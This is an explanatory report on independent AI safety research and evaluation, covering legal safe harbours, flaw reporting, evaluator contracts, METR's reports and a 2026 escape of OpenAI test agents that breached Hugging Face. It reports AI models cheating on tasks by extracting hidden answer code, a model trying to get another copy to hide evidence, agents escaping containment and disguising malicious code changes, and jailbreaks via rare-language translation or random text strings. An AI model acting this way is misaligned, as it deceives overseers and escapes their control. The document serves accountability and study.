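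The group published an open letter alongside its proposal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the group's members. The brief also notes that many companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities".

### A promise not to sue

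Longpre and colleagues drafted wording for companies to adopt. In the first part, the legal safe harbour, the company promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. It agrees to treat the research as authorised access under the American hacking law, to make no claim under section 1201 of the copyright code for bypassing technical locks, and to waive any conflicting parts of its terms. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith.

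The company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, and the researcher must be able to justify their conduct in court. The idea came from an earlier proposal for social media research by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. That proposal would protect people based on their conduct, regardless of who they were.

One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues replied that the protection depends on what a person did, which a court would examine afterwards. A company could still sue someone who used its chatbot to plan a fraud, because that person would have broken the law and the reporting rules. This reply is convincing for the legal promise, since the company gives up only the right to sue people who followed its rules.

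Testers also risk prosecution, because in some countries it is a crime to generate certain images, even to test whether a model will produce them. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments to write clear rules for testers who work with illegal material. They cited the Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research as an example of how a government could do this without new legislation.

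### A promise not to close accounts

A company can stop a researcher without going to court, as Facebook did when it disabled the accounts of the New York University team. The proposal's second part, the technical safe harbour, therefore covers accounts. The company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers and not to restrict research because it is against the company's interests. It also offers independent review of applications for access and a transparent appeal for suspended users, and it reinstates good-faith projects that it has penalised.

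Misuse is a more serious objection. If a company leaves a suspicious account open, the person behind it may already have dangerous instructions by the time anyone reviews the case. Longpre and colleagues suggested that researchers register with the company before starting, stating who they are, where they work, which banned topics they intend to test and when. If its monitoring flagged an account, the company would look for a registration and could suspend the account if there was none. If there was one, the company would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, had kept to the plan and had followed the reporting rules.

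A company that was still worried could suspend the account, but would have to explain its reasons to the researcher's institution or supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and within a fixed period such as 30 days.

Registration would probably stop most impostors, but it would also exclude some of the people the proposal was meant to help. Southen, a working artist whose suspension is the only one the proposal describes in any detail, might well have failed the test of belonging to a recognised institution. Journalists and hobbyists would have the same problem. The promise not to sue covers anyone who follows the rules, but the promise about accounts therefore works best for people at universities and established nonprofits.

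Reviewing applications also costs money, and some companies already had more than they could handle. Longpre and colleagues proposed handing the work to universities, nonprofits and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that gives researchers computing power and other resources. Each organisation would approve its own researchers and answer for any misuse through its accounts. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for access to social media data.

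This would reduce the companies' costs, but mainly by moving them to the universities, which might reject the more alarming projects to avoid blame. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that a company could also pick a few friendly partners. As a fallback, they proposed that companies keep control of access but publish their criteria and decisions, so that others could at least see whom the companies turned away.

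### From a harmful answer to a published result

In return for these promises, researchers must test only the systems the company's policy covers and avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming other users. They must not deliberately look at other people's data, and if a flaw exposes some, they must stop, report it at once and delete their copies. They must report what they find promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

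Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a chatbot refuses requests for self-harm instructions as reliably in Zulu as in English. Earlier researchers had got past GPT-4's refusals by translating requests into languages that are rare in training data. The researcher registers the project and sends the chatbot 100 requests in each language. The chatbot answers two of the English requests and 40 of the Zulu ones. The company's monitoring flags the account, but an employee finds the registration and leaves the account open.

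The researcher reports the result the same day, along with the requests that worked. The company can fix the problem, point out mistakes in the test or do nothing. After 90 days the researcher publishes the figures, with a few shortened examples but no usable instructions. Without a safe harbour, the company could have closed the researcher's account after the first few requests, or threatened to sue when it received the report.

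As with software flaws, the company cannot block publication, so a researcher who has no contract with the company has something close to a right to publish. The main gap is that the company writes the policy and could set a waiting period much longer than 90 days.

Companies might also worry about trade secrets. Ordinary customers can see some secret material, though not much. At the October workshop Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described attacks that recovered personal information from a model's training data and others that copied part of a commercial model. Longpre and colleagues admitted that confidentiality would be harder to ensure if many more people had access, but answered that the usual reporting rules already restrict what researchers may publish. Those rules seem adequate for tests like the one in Zulu, which reveal only that the product has a fault.

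Dangerous details are harder to deal with, because 90 days may be too short to fix a model. The same trick may also work on other companies' chatbots, and those companies may not have been told about it. The 2024 proposal had no good answer to this, and some of its authors returned to the problem a year later.

### What OpenAI and Cohere changed

OpenAI responded to an early draft before the proposal was public. In late January 2024, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest of the seven to full legal protection, but they were unsure which activities it covered. The word "academic", for instance, might exclude artists. They emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and received no reply.

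Cohere's usage policy allowed "intentional stress testing" and attacks on its models, provided that testers reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the attack responsibly. This permission was unusually broad, but Cohere did not explicitly promise not to sue.

In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who had co-written the original proposal, took the idea to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They argued that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. In February 2025, the Stanford HAI brief still described no major developer as offering comprehensive protection.

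### The Copyright Office's refusal

Other campaigners asked the US government for legal protection. In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption from section 1201 for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, and the Hacking Policy Council wanted it to cover other harmful output too. Academics including Klyman supported them, and the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research. Opponents included an association of app makers and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The licensing bodies feared that people could use an exemption for AI systems to unlock disc players, since manufacturers were starting to put AI in them.

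In October 2024 Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Perlmutter accepted that the research was important and probably did not infringe copyright. But section 1201 applies only to bypassing technical locks, and she did not think the researchers were doing that. She considered the three obstacles they had described:

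- **Accounts.** A suspended researcher who opens a new account with a different credit card still logs in with a valid password. Most trial courts that had considered this kind of behaviour did not treat it as bypassing a lock.
- **Rate limits.** Companies cap how many requests a user may send in a given time. A researcher who waits between requests is complying with the cap.
- **Guardrails.** Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters that block others. A jailbreak goes through the same processing as any other request, and no password or key separates the allowed requests from the forbidden ones.

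Perlmutter concluded that an exemption would not help, because the real obstacle was the companies' control over their accounts and terms. To support this, she cited Longpre and colleagues' observation that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions. They had made that point to argue for a second promise from companies.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the reasoning because it meant that common research methods do not break section 1201 on their own. That is useful to a researcher who receives a threatening letter, though a court might disagree. Perlmutter based her findings on the evidence she was given and noted that she was not approving of the conduct. The NTIA thought that certain prompts could count as bypassing a lock and supported an exemption (Federal Register, 2024). Perlmutter described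 strings of seemingly random text, which some researchers add to a request to get past a model's training, as the closest example to traditional circumvention. An exemption would have removed the legal doubt for three years.

The Librarian urged Congress to take up the issue, saying that section 1201 was poorly suited to settling policy on new technologies. Petitions for the next round of exemptions were due on 24 August 2026 and the first comments are due on 7 December, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider, so the exemption for security researchers should last until October 2030.

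### Whom to tell about a flaw

A safe harbour protects researchers who report a flaw, but they still need to know where to send the report. Carlini told the workshop that people who test software for a living have rules about whom to tell and when, but when he found a flaw in an AI model, he wrote a paper and posted it online. He was not sure whom to notify when a flaw affected both a model's developer and every company that had built a product on the model.

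In March 2025, 34 authors from AI, law and security, including people who worked at Google and Microsoft, proposed a reporting system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarised it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would fill in a standard form naming the system, the time of the test, the flaw, the policy it violates and the steps for reproducing it. For harmful answers, the form should also state how often they occur, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time and a single screenshot proves little. In the Zulu example, 40 harmful answers out of 100 would give the developer a figure to check and to compare with its results after a repair.

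The 34 authors also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who might need to act on it. That could include the developer, app makers, sites that host models, government agencies and eventually the public. The Zulu researcher would then not have to guess which other chatbots had the same fault. For sensitive flaws, the centre would decide how long to wait before publishing and handle requests for more time.

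This handles the problem of dangerous detail better than a fixed 90 days, because the company with the faulty product would no longer set the timetable alone. Flaws that nobody knows how to repair would remain difficult, because each request for a few more months might look reasonable and the public might never learn of the danger.

The 2025 proposal also improved the promise not to sue. Companies would take no legal action unless they had evidence that a researcher had broken their rules, so researchers would not have to prove good faith first. Longpre and Appel also wanted companies to extend their bug bounties beyond security and to let researchers report flaws anonymously and track their reports, which emailing a company does not allow.

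### HackerOne's standard wording

HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that use HackerOne to invite hackers to test their products can now add the new wording to their programmes with a single setting. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the safe harbour was meant to build on the Justice Department's policy and HackerOne's earlier wording for security research.

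The new text protects people who test how a model behaves, try to get past its safety measures or look for unintended output. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that a company may not decide by itself whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to accepted best practice. A company may withdraw the protection afterwards only if there is clear evidence of bad faith. These rules would deal with the "sole discretion" that Longpre and colleagues had criticised at Anthropic and Meta.

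But adoption is voluntary. New customers get the wording for security research automatically, while they have to opt in to the AI version. Opting in does not add to the systems a company has opened to testing, so a company could adopt the promise and still exclude its main chatbot. HackerOne's explanation also covers legal action but not account suspensions, which researchers had feared at least as much.

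### Developers' terms in 2026

Developers' terms still vary widely. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), which compares several companies' terms, identifies this variation as perhaps the greatest difficulty for researchers. Some restrictions affect studies that involve no dangerous material. Anthropic's limits on inferring people's emotions could stop a researcher from using its models to study loneliness or political feeling. Its ban on deceptive techniques creates uncertainty for psychologists, who often mislead volunteers about the purpose of an experiment and explain afterwards. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all have terms on passing a chatbot off as human, which could affect studies of whether people can tell the two apart.

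OpenAI invites good-faith hackers to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", which does not clearly cover harmful or biased answers. Its bug bounty page sets out the detailed rules.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called for essentially the same two protections that researchers had requested almost two years earlier, but for auditors as well as independent researchers. The protections would not cover anyone who took or misused sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that developers could act without waiting for a law, by publishing explicit permission to test, opening a reporting channel for many kinds of harm and promising not to retaliate. They would have had little reason to recommend these steps if they were already normal practice. The EU's code of practice also contains some protection for evaluators, but only for those who test the models of companies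 that sign it.

The leading developers would lose little by adopting the legal promise in full, and the objections to it are weak. The promise about accounts is more demanding, because a company has to leave some suspicious accounts open and may sometimes be wrong about them. This probably helps explain why companies have gone further in protecting researchers from lawsuits than from account suspensions.

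### Where the protection ends

Longpre and colleagues limited their proposal to products already on the market, so a safe harbour lets researchers test only the versions that customers can use. Researchers often want more, such as a version that stays the same throughout a study. Academics told the Copyright Office that companies sometimes change or withdraw a model while researchers are testing it, and a promise not to sue does not prevent this.

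A safe harbour also does not oblige a company to respond. A developer can ignore the Zulu researcher's report for 90 days without fixing the fault, and all the researcher can do is publish. Publication may embarrass the company into acting, as it seems to have done with face-analysis software, but by then people will have been using the faulty product for months.

SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and GPT-5.6 Sol without its safety filters. A promise not to sue customers or suspend their accounts would not have given it that access.

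## Testing under contract, 2023 to mid-2026

Evaluators who want to test an unreleased model, or one without its safety filters, have to sign an agreement with the developer. Between 2023 and mid-2026 these agreements gave a few evaluators much deeper access, but their freedom to publish grew more slowly. In June 2026 OpenAI could still legally stop an evaluator from publishing some of its conclusions.

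### The first pilots

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, where METR was then a project. The testers examined whether the model could copy itself to new computers and gather money or other resources on its own, and they ran a similar pilot on Anthropic's Claude. They never had the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that the final version had relevant improvements, such as handling longer texts, and that a reliable judgement would need more experiments.

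In 2024 METR said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model, as some people had assumed, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. It had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release. METR was talking to developers about formal arrangements with guaranteed access, but had none yet.

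In the system card, OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had examined early versions of GPT-4 and gave its own account of the results. The testers had no agreed way to dispute that account.

### A benchmark with an undisclosed sponsor

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of hard mathematics problems that it had commissioned from mathematicians. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

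In January 2025 a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, confirmed that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the sponsor until around the time of o3's launch. It had also barred Epoch from revealing that OpenAI could see many of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems.

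Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April and measured a score of about 10 per cent. This does not show that OpenAI broke its promise, because OpenAI may have used more computing power, the two tests covered different sets of problems, and the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

The contract let Epoch publish scores and kept only the sponsor secret. For six weeks, readers believed FrontierMath came from an evaluator with no tie to the companies it measured, and nothing in the published test could have corrected them. Such a clause is easy to overlook in arguments about publication because the evaluator can release every result and still mislead people.

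### GPT-5 and OpenAI's approval

METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, on better terms than before in almost every respect. It had the model for four weeks and could read GPT-5's full reasoning traces, the text a model generates as it works through a task. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether anything might make the test results misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident in its measurements, and an automated review of the traces suggested that the model was probably not hiding its abilities.

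METR concluded that GPT-5 did not pose a catastrophic risk through any of three routes: speeding up AI research more than tenfold, spreading on its own, or sabotaging the people testing it. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quoted Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, as saying that the extra access had made the evaluation more meaningful than those of past models.

In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR (2025) disclosed this at the top of the page and added that no other report on its website had needed a company's approval. Its earlier reports had drawn on less sensitive information, so deeper access had reduced METR's freedom to publish.

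Lucas Sato, a METR employee, later wrote that METR had removed details and exact wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the reasoning traces, and background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. According to Sato, none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

That is probably true, and none of the three items sounds like a hidden warning. But METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's answers to the checklist, so the cuts removed some of the evidence readers need to judge that confidence. The approval requirement also makes a reassuring conclusion less convincing, however fully the cuts are listed, because OpenAI would have decided whether an alarming one appeared.

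METR at least told its readers about the condition. None of the articles from the Danish drug trials whose protocols restricted publication mentioned the restriction.

### What OpenAI's contracts say

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One clause lets testers use their work for noncommercial research and publication, but they need OpenAI's written permission to reveal confidential information and its written approval before publication. Confidential information includes any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date, all of that model's outputs, and the tester's own work with it.

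What a tester may reveal therefore depends on what OpenAI releases. If a tester finds that a model is very good at breaking into computer networks and OpenAI uses it only internally, this clause keeps the finding confidential, even though OpenAI's staff may be using the model every day. If OpenAI later releases the model, the clause no longer prevents publication, but OpenAI must still approve the text.

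OpenAI said it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit its review to those grounds. The clause also sets no deadline for OpenAI to answer and gives testers no way to appeal a refusal. The excerpts are only illustrations, so some testers may have better terms. One excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except those covering trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work on the public version of a model without approval.

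Another clause makes the terms of the agreement confidential too. Under this wording, a tester would need OpenAI's consent even to tell readers that OpenAI had approved the report. OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing the excerpts, and it allowed METR to describe its own terms.

OpenAI also offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. It listed reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that had come out after it had reviewed them. The list shows that OpenAI lets critical outsiders publish, but it cannot include reports that OpenAI refused, and testers would be bound to keep quiet about a refusal.

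### AEF-1

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, published the first version of AEF-1. The standard's authors, as listed in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), include Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the forum, and staff of METR and SecureBio. Evaluators thus wrote the rules for evaluators, much as American accountants set their own auditing standards until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The document runs to about 19 pages. Its main conditions are these:

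- **Control.** The developer whose system is under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. A developer's subsidiary would fail.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The evaluator must clearly disclose any potential conflict. This includes shares that the developer's competitors own in the evaluator, and staff on the project who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.
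- **Access and time.** The evaluator needs enough access and time to support its claims, often at least 20 business days. METR had about that long with GPT-5, and SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra.
- **Disclosure of conditions.** The evaluator fills in a checklist, so that readers can see how it worked and which conditions it met.

The rule on control makes some arrangements unacceptable, but the rule on conflicts requires only disclosure. An evaluator with several conflicts can still comply by listing them. This is reasonable in a field where almost everyone with the right skills has some tie to a developer, but it works only if the checklist includes the right questions.

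Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argued that the checklist leaves gaps in judging an evaluator's independence. It covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer, which leaves out people who recently resigned, finished a consulting job or are discussing a job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months. One researcher who had left OpenAI for METR is credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI, and the report's checklist does not mention the earlier job. Bak-Coleman also noticed that the rule on control covers only the developer under test, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking the rule, provided that the evaluator disclosed any shares the competitor held.

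The forum could close most of these gaps with a few extra questions. Asking about recent jobs would serve readers better than a ban on former employees, who often understand a developer's systems best. Bak-Coleman's objection that no checklist can deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back is much harder to answer.

The standard is voluntary, so a developer that refuses to give an evaluator 20 days breaks no rule, but the evaluator can now tell readers that the developer fell short of a published norm. In September 2026 AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cited early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all organisations whose staff had helped to write the standard or run the forum.

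### What auditing would add

A month after AEF-1 appeared, Brundage and colleagues compared outside assessments of AI with audits in other industries. They found that developers controlled much of what the public learned. System cards often left out the evaluators' methods, and some did not name the evaluators. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few could read reasoning traces or internal documents.

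The tests also had weaknesses. Questions from some benchmarks had leaked into models' training data, and red-teaming results depended on the testers' skill. Companies and evaluators seldom published a substantive threat model, which is an account of exactly how a system might cause harm. Without one, readers can't easily tell whether a test measured the right thing.

Assessments also covered too little. Most were one-time tests of a model, though developers often update their systems without letting evaluators test them again. Few covered how a company monitors its systems, who makes its safety decisions, or whether staff feel able to raise problems. Companies took part voluntarily, and evaluators depended on their goodwill.

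The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues proposed, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs), differ in how much the auditor checks directly:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Baseline for the most capable AI systems generally |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
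| AAL-3 | More of the company's claims directly, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

If a developer says it monitors everything its AI agents do on its internal network, an auditor working at the lowest level might read the developer's description of the monitoring and check that it makes sense. With more access, the auditor could compare the description with internal records and interview staff. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to know that the records were complete and that the developer had not set up a special system for the visit, much as PIP switched to the approved gel before inspections.

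METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, which Brundage and colleagues placed at AAL-1, fits this description. METR said it had assumed good faith behind many of Anthropic's answers, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. The levels are useful because they separate two reasons for doubting an evaluator's conclusion. The evaluator may have believed a false statement, even if it was completely free to publish, or it may have had to keep the results quiet, even if it checked everything.

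Brundage and colleagues also wanted audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. A March finding about a company's monitoring system would lapse if the company replaced the system in April. They proposed standard contract terms to stop companies from choosing auditors they expect to be lenient, and waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors. They proposed that a public-interest body modelled on the PCAOB supervise auditors.

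### Four companies and one report

The agreements behind METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, were clearly better than the terms for GPT-5. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces. They also told METR how their staff used AI, how they monitored it and how quickly it was improving. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) called the access "unprecedented".

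Earlier evaluations had looked at one model shortly before its release. METR now looked at whole companies, so it could study models that customers might never see. It asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing or agreeing. As in a criminal investigation, METR considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected this to become easier in the following months.

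METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a week's notice before publication, and this led only to small corrections and additions.

Because the companies could not veto the report, readers can take its conclusions as METR's own views, which they could not be sure of with the GPT-5 report. But the companies could still influence what readers saw in several ways, which METR described in a footnote.

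Companies could redact material from METR's report, and METR mentioned a company's cuts only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. The report opens by stating that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important. This statement resembles an auditor's unqualified opinion, and readers can hold METR to it. However, METR admitted that the judgement was subjective, that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to cuts, and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Readers can therefore check less of METR's reasoning than it would have liked to show them.

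The silent exit has a more serious effect on what readers can infer. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave for any reason and METR would not tell the public. If ten companies join an assessment, three have serious problems, and two of those three leave before publication, the report covers eight companies, only one of which has a serious problem. Readers see a rate of one in eight instead of three in ten.

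Nothing suggests that a fifth company left METR's assessment, but the terms would have hidden a departure. A developer missing from the report may have left, declined to join, or never been invited. METR's confidentiality rules (2026) also cover its relationships with companies, so an outsider could not expect to find out by asking.

METR offered companies the option to withdraw without public notice because it needed good relations with them, and all four might not have taken part otherwise. A company that fears an embarrassing public departure may decline to join. Still, METR could have published a list of participants at the start, much as medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients. Readers would then have known if a company left.

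METR also softened parts of its report. It left out certain unflattering claims when they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. A careful editor would cut weak and irrelevant claims anyway, so the lack of comparisons matters more to the public. Readers learned that agents at these companies could plausibly go rogue on a small scale, but not which company had the weakest monitoring. *Gender Shades* published error rates next to company names, which puts much more pressure on each company than a general finding about four companies does.

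The companies had little reason to use these terms except against bad news. The report's worrying conclusion, that small rogue deployments were plausible, is therefore easier to trust than its reassuring one, because it survived a process that gave the companies several chances to weaken it or withdraw. The reassuring conclusion might have looked different if a company with poor security had quietly left, or if other experts could have examined the removed details.

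METR stood by its conclusions and said the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". It wanted clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

### OpenAI's approval returns

The new terms did not become standard. On 26 June 2026, about a month after the Frontier Risk Report, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had again reviewed and approved. METR had accepted the same condition in November 2025 for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

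METR (2026) explained the condition more fully this time. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential material but would not interfere with conclusions about risk, and it made no changes that it considered problematic. METR was free to publish anything based only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warned that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

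The report included findings unfavourable to OpenAI. METR usually measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on these tasks than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but did not trust any of its figures. METR also reported that OpenAI had told it about incidents such as the model trying to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour.

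OpenAI approved all of this, which is good evidence that it did not use its veto to suppress embarrassing facts. But METR's most important conclusion, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, was reassuring. METR's own measurements were unreliable, so it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had suggested the opposite and OpenAI had not published them, METR might have needed permission to disclose them.

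The informal understanding protects METR only while OpenAI honours it. OpenAI may well do so for years, but it is most likely to be tempted to break the understanding when a finding threatens a launch, which is also when the public would most need the finding.

### Dependence without payment

METR refuses money from AI companies, which removes the conflict that compromised the auditors in Gujarat. But it still needs things that only the companies can give, including free use of their models for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company withdrew that access, it would slow down METR's work on things unrelated to that company.

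METR has also disclosed that its need for access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may get less testing time the next year, even if no one threatens it. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to give useful results, which leaves developers to choose the timing and depth.

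METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report is the best evidence that this kind of dependence affects published work. METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships influenced the offer of a silent exit and its decisions about which cuts to fight. Few evaluators have been this open, and the rest may face the same pressure without mentioning it.

The field is small, which makes personal ties to the companies hard to avoid and adds to this dependence. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, who study the models of companies with thousands of employees. Stosz and two members of METR's staff helped write both AEF-1 and the auditing paper, so much of the field's thinking about its own standards comes from the same few people.

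*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as depending more on the arrangements around an evaluation than on the evaluator. It examines who controls the computing power, data, funding and access to models, and whether participants can publish, repeat and continue the work. It recommends written, multi-year access terms. In the case of Kenya's part in a joint government test of AI agents, it found that Kenya's access came through the exercise itself, and that the public record did not state how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it.

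Long-term access would probably help evaluators more than money. The common fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed would spare small assessors from asking each developer for fees, but a developer could still refuse them access to its next model. An evaluator with guaranteed access for three years could publish a harsh report in the first year without losing access in the second.

### The case for contracts

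Defenders of these agreements can point out that for most of this period the alternative was no inside access at all. Outsiders could not have learned from public products how four rival companies monitor their internal agents. Ordinary customers could not have read an unreleased model's raw reasoning, where an evaluator might notice the model deliberately doing badly on a test.

Brundage and colleagues expected this kind of access to become more important. Developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use or selected customers. They may also publish less about their safeguards, because criminals could use the details to get around them. As models become more capable of deceiving people, their final answers will reveal less about how they work. Better access also makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability or exaggerate one.

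Confidential work can improve safety directly. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it tested how dangerous they might become if someone deliberately retrained them for biological or computer attacks. Few outsiders could have run such an experiment, so OpenAI showed its methods and results to outside reviewers over several weeks. It changed the experiment in response to their advice, and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the others. Readers of METR's reports usually can't see such disagreements, because the companies' requests for cuts stay private.

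METR also argued that developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and that pilots are easier to run without formal oversight. These arguments are strongest for the early work, because in 2023 nobody knew which information an evaluator would need, and a demand for unrestricted publication might have prevented the evaluations altogether. The arguments were weaker by 2026, when METR had completed a dozen evaluations with OpenAI or Anthropic and the Frontier Risk Report had shown that four large developers would accept a public report they could not veto.

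METR's terms had improved since the GPT-4 pilot, when it had no right to disclose anything. By mid-2026 it could describe its contracts, list the limits on its work and, in one case, publish without approval. But each improvement was negotiated for a single engagement, so OpenAI could return to the older terms for its next model. METR tentatively planned a second industry-wide assessment for late 2026, and by November several developers had signed broader agreements that brought evaluators inside their companies.

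## Evaluators inside the companies, July to December 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Evaluators who test a model just before its release could not have caught this, because the agents were running inside OpenAI and the main model involved was internal. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. By December four outside organisations had agreements to work inside OpenAI, and one of them was publicly complaining that it could not see enough to do its job.

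### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July METR published advice on how independent researchers could investigate incidents of this kind, including which questions to answer, what access they might need and how to share their findings. OpenAI then asked outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did so in August. They had two days on site at first. OpenAI invited them back twice after gaps in the data limited their early drafts, and Mother Jones put the total at six days.

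OpenAI let the investigators study only what the agents had done from 7 to 13 July, although the activity began earlier and continued afterwards. The seven questions they had to answer did not include why the agents had behaved this way or whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. About 95 per cent of the activity came from one internal model. The investigators could not run it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI could also redact their report before publication.

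OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had broken into another company's systems. But investigators who cannot run a model cannot change its task slightly and see whether it misbehaves again, which is probably the most direct way to learn why it misbehaved. Limiting investigators to one week of the incident is harder to defend. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on that claim, and the investigators could not have tested it in August, because they saw one week of one incident.

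Three people could not read all the agents' records in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI models, mainly OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the breach. OpenAI supplied the computing, worth about $400,000 at its usual prices. CNBC reported that METR accepted no payment for the work. In one case an agent had passed off a malicious change to someone else's software as harmless, and the AI summary given to the investigators did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI's check flagged that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

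The investigators found no specific evidence that either AI had played the deception down on purpose, and they disclosed the problem. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the AI's output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". With more time on site, they could have checked more of it by hand. The public still got a second account of the breach, from people who said what they had not been able to examine.

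### The September pledges

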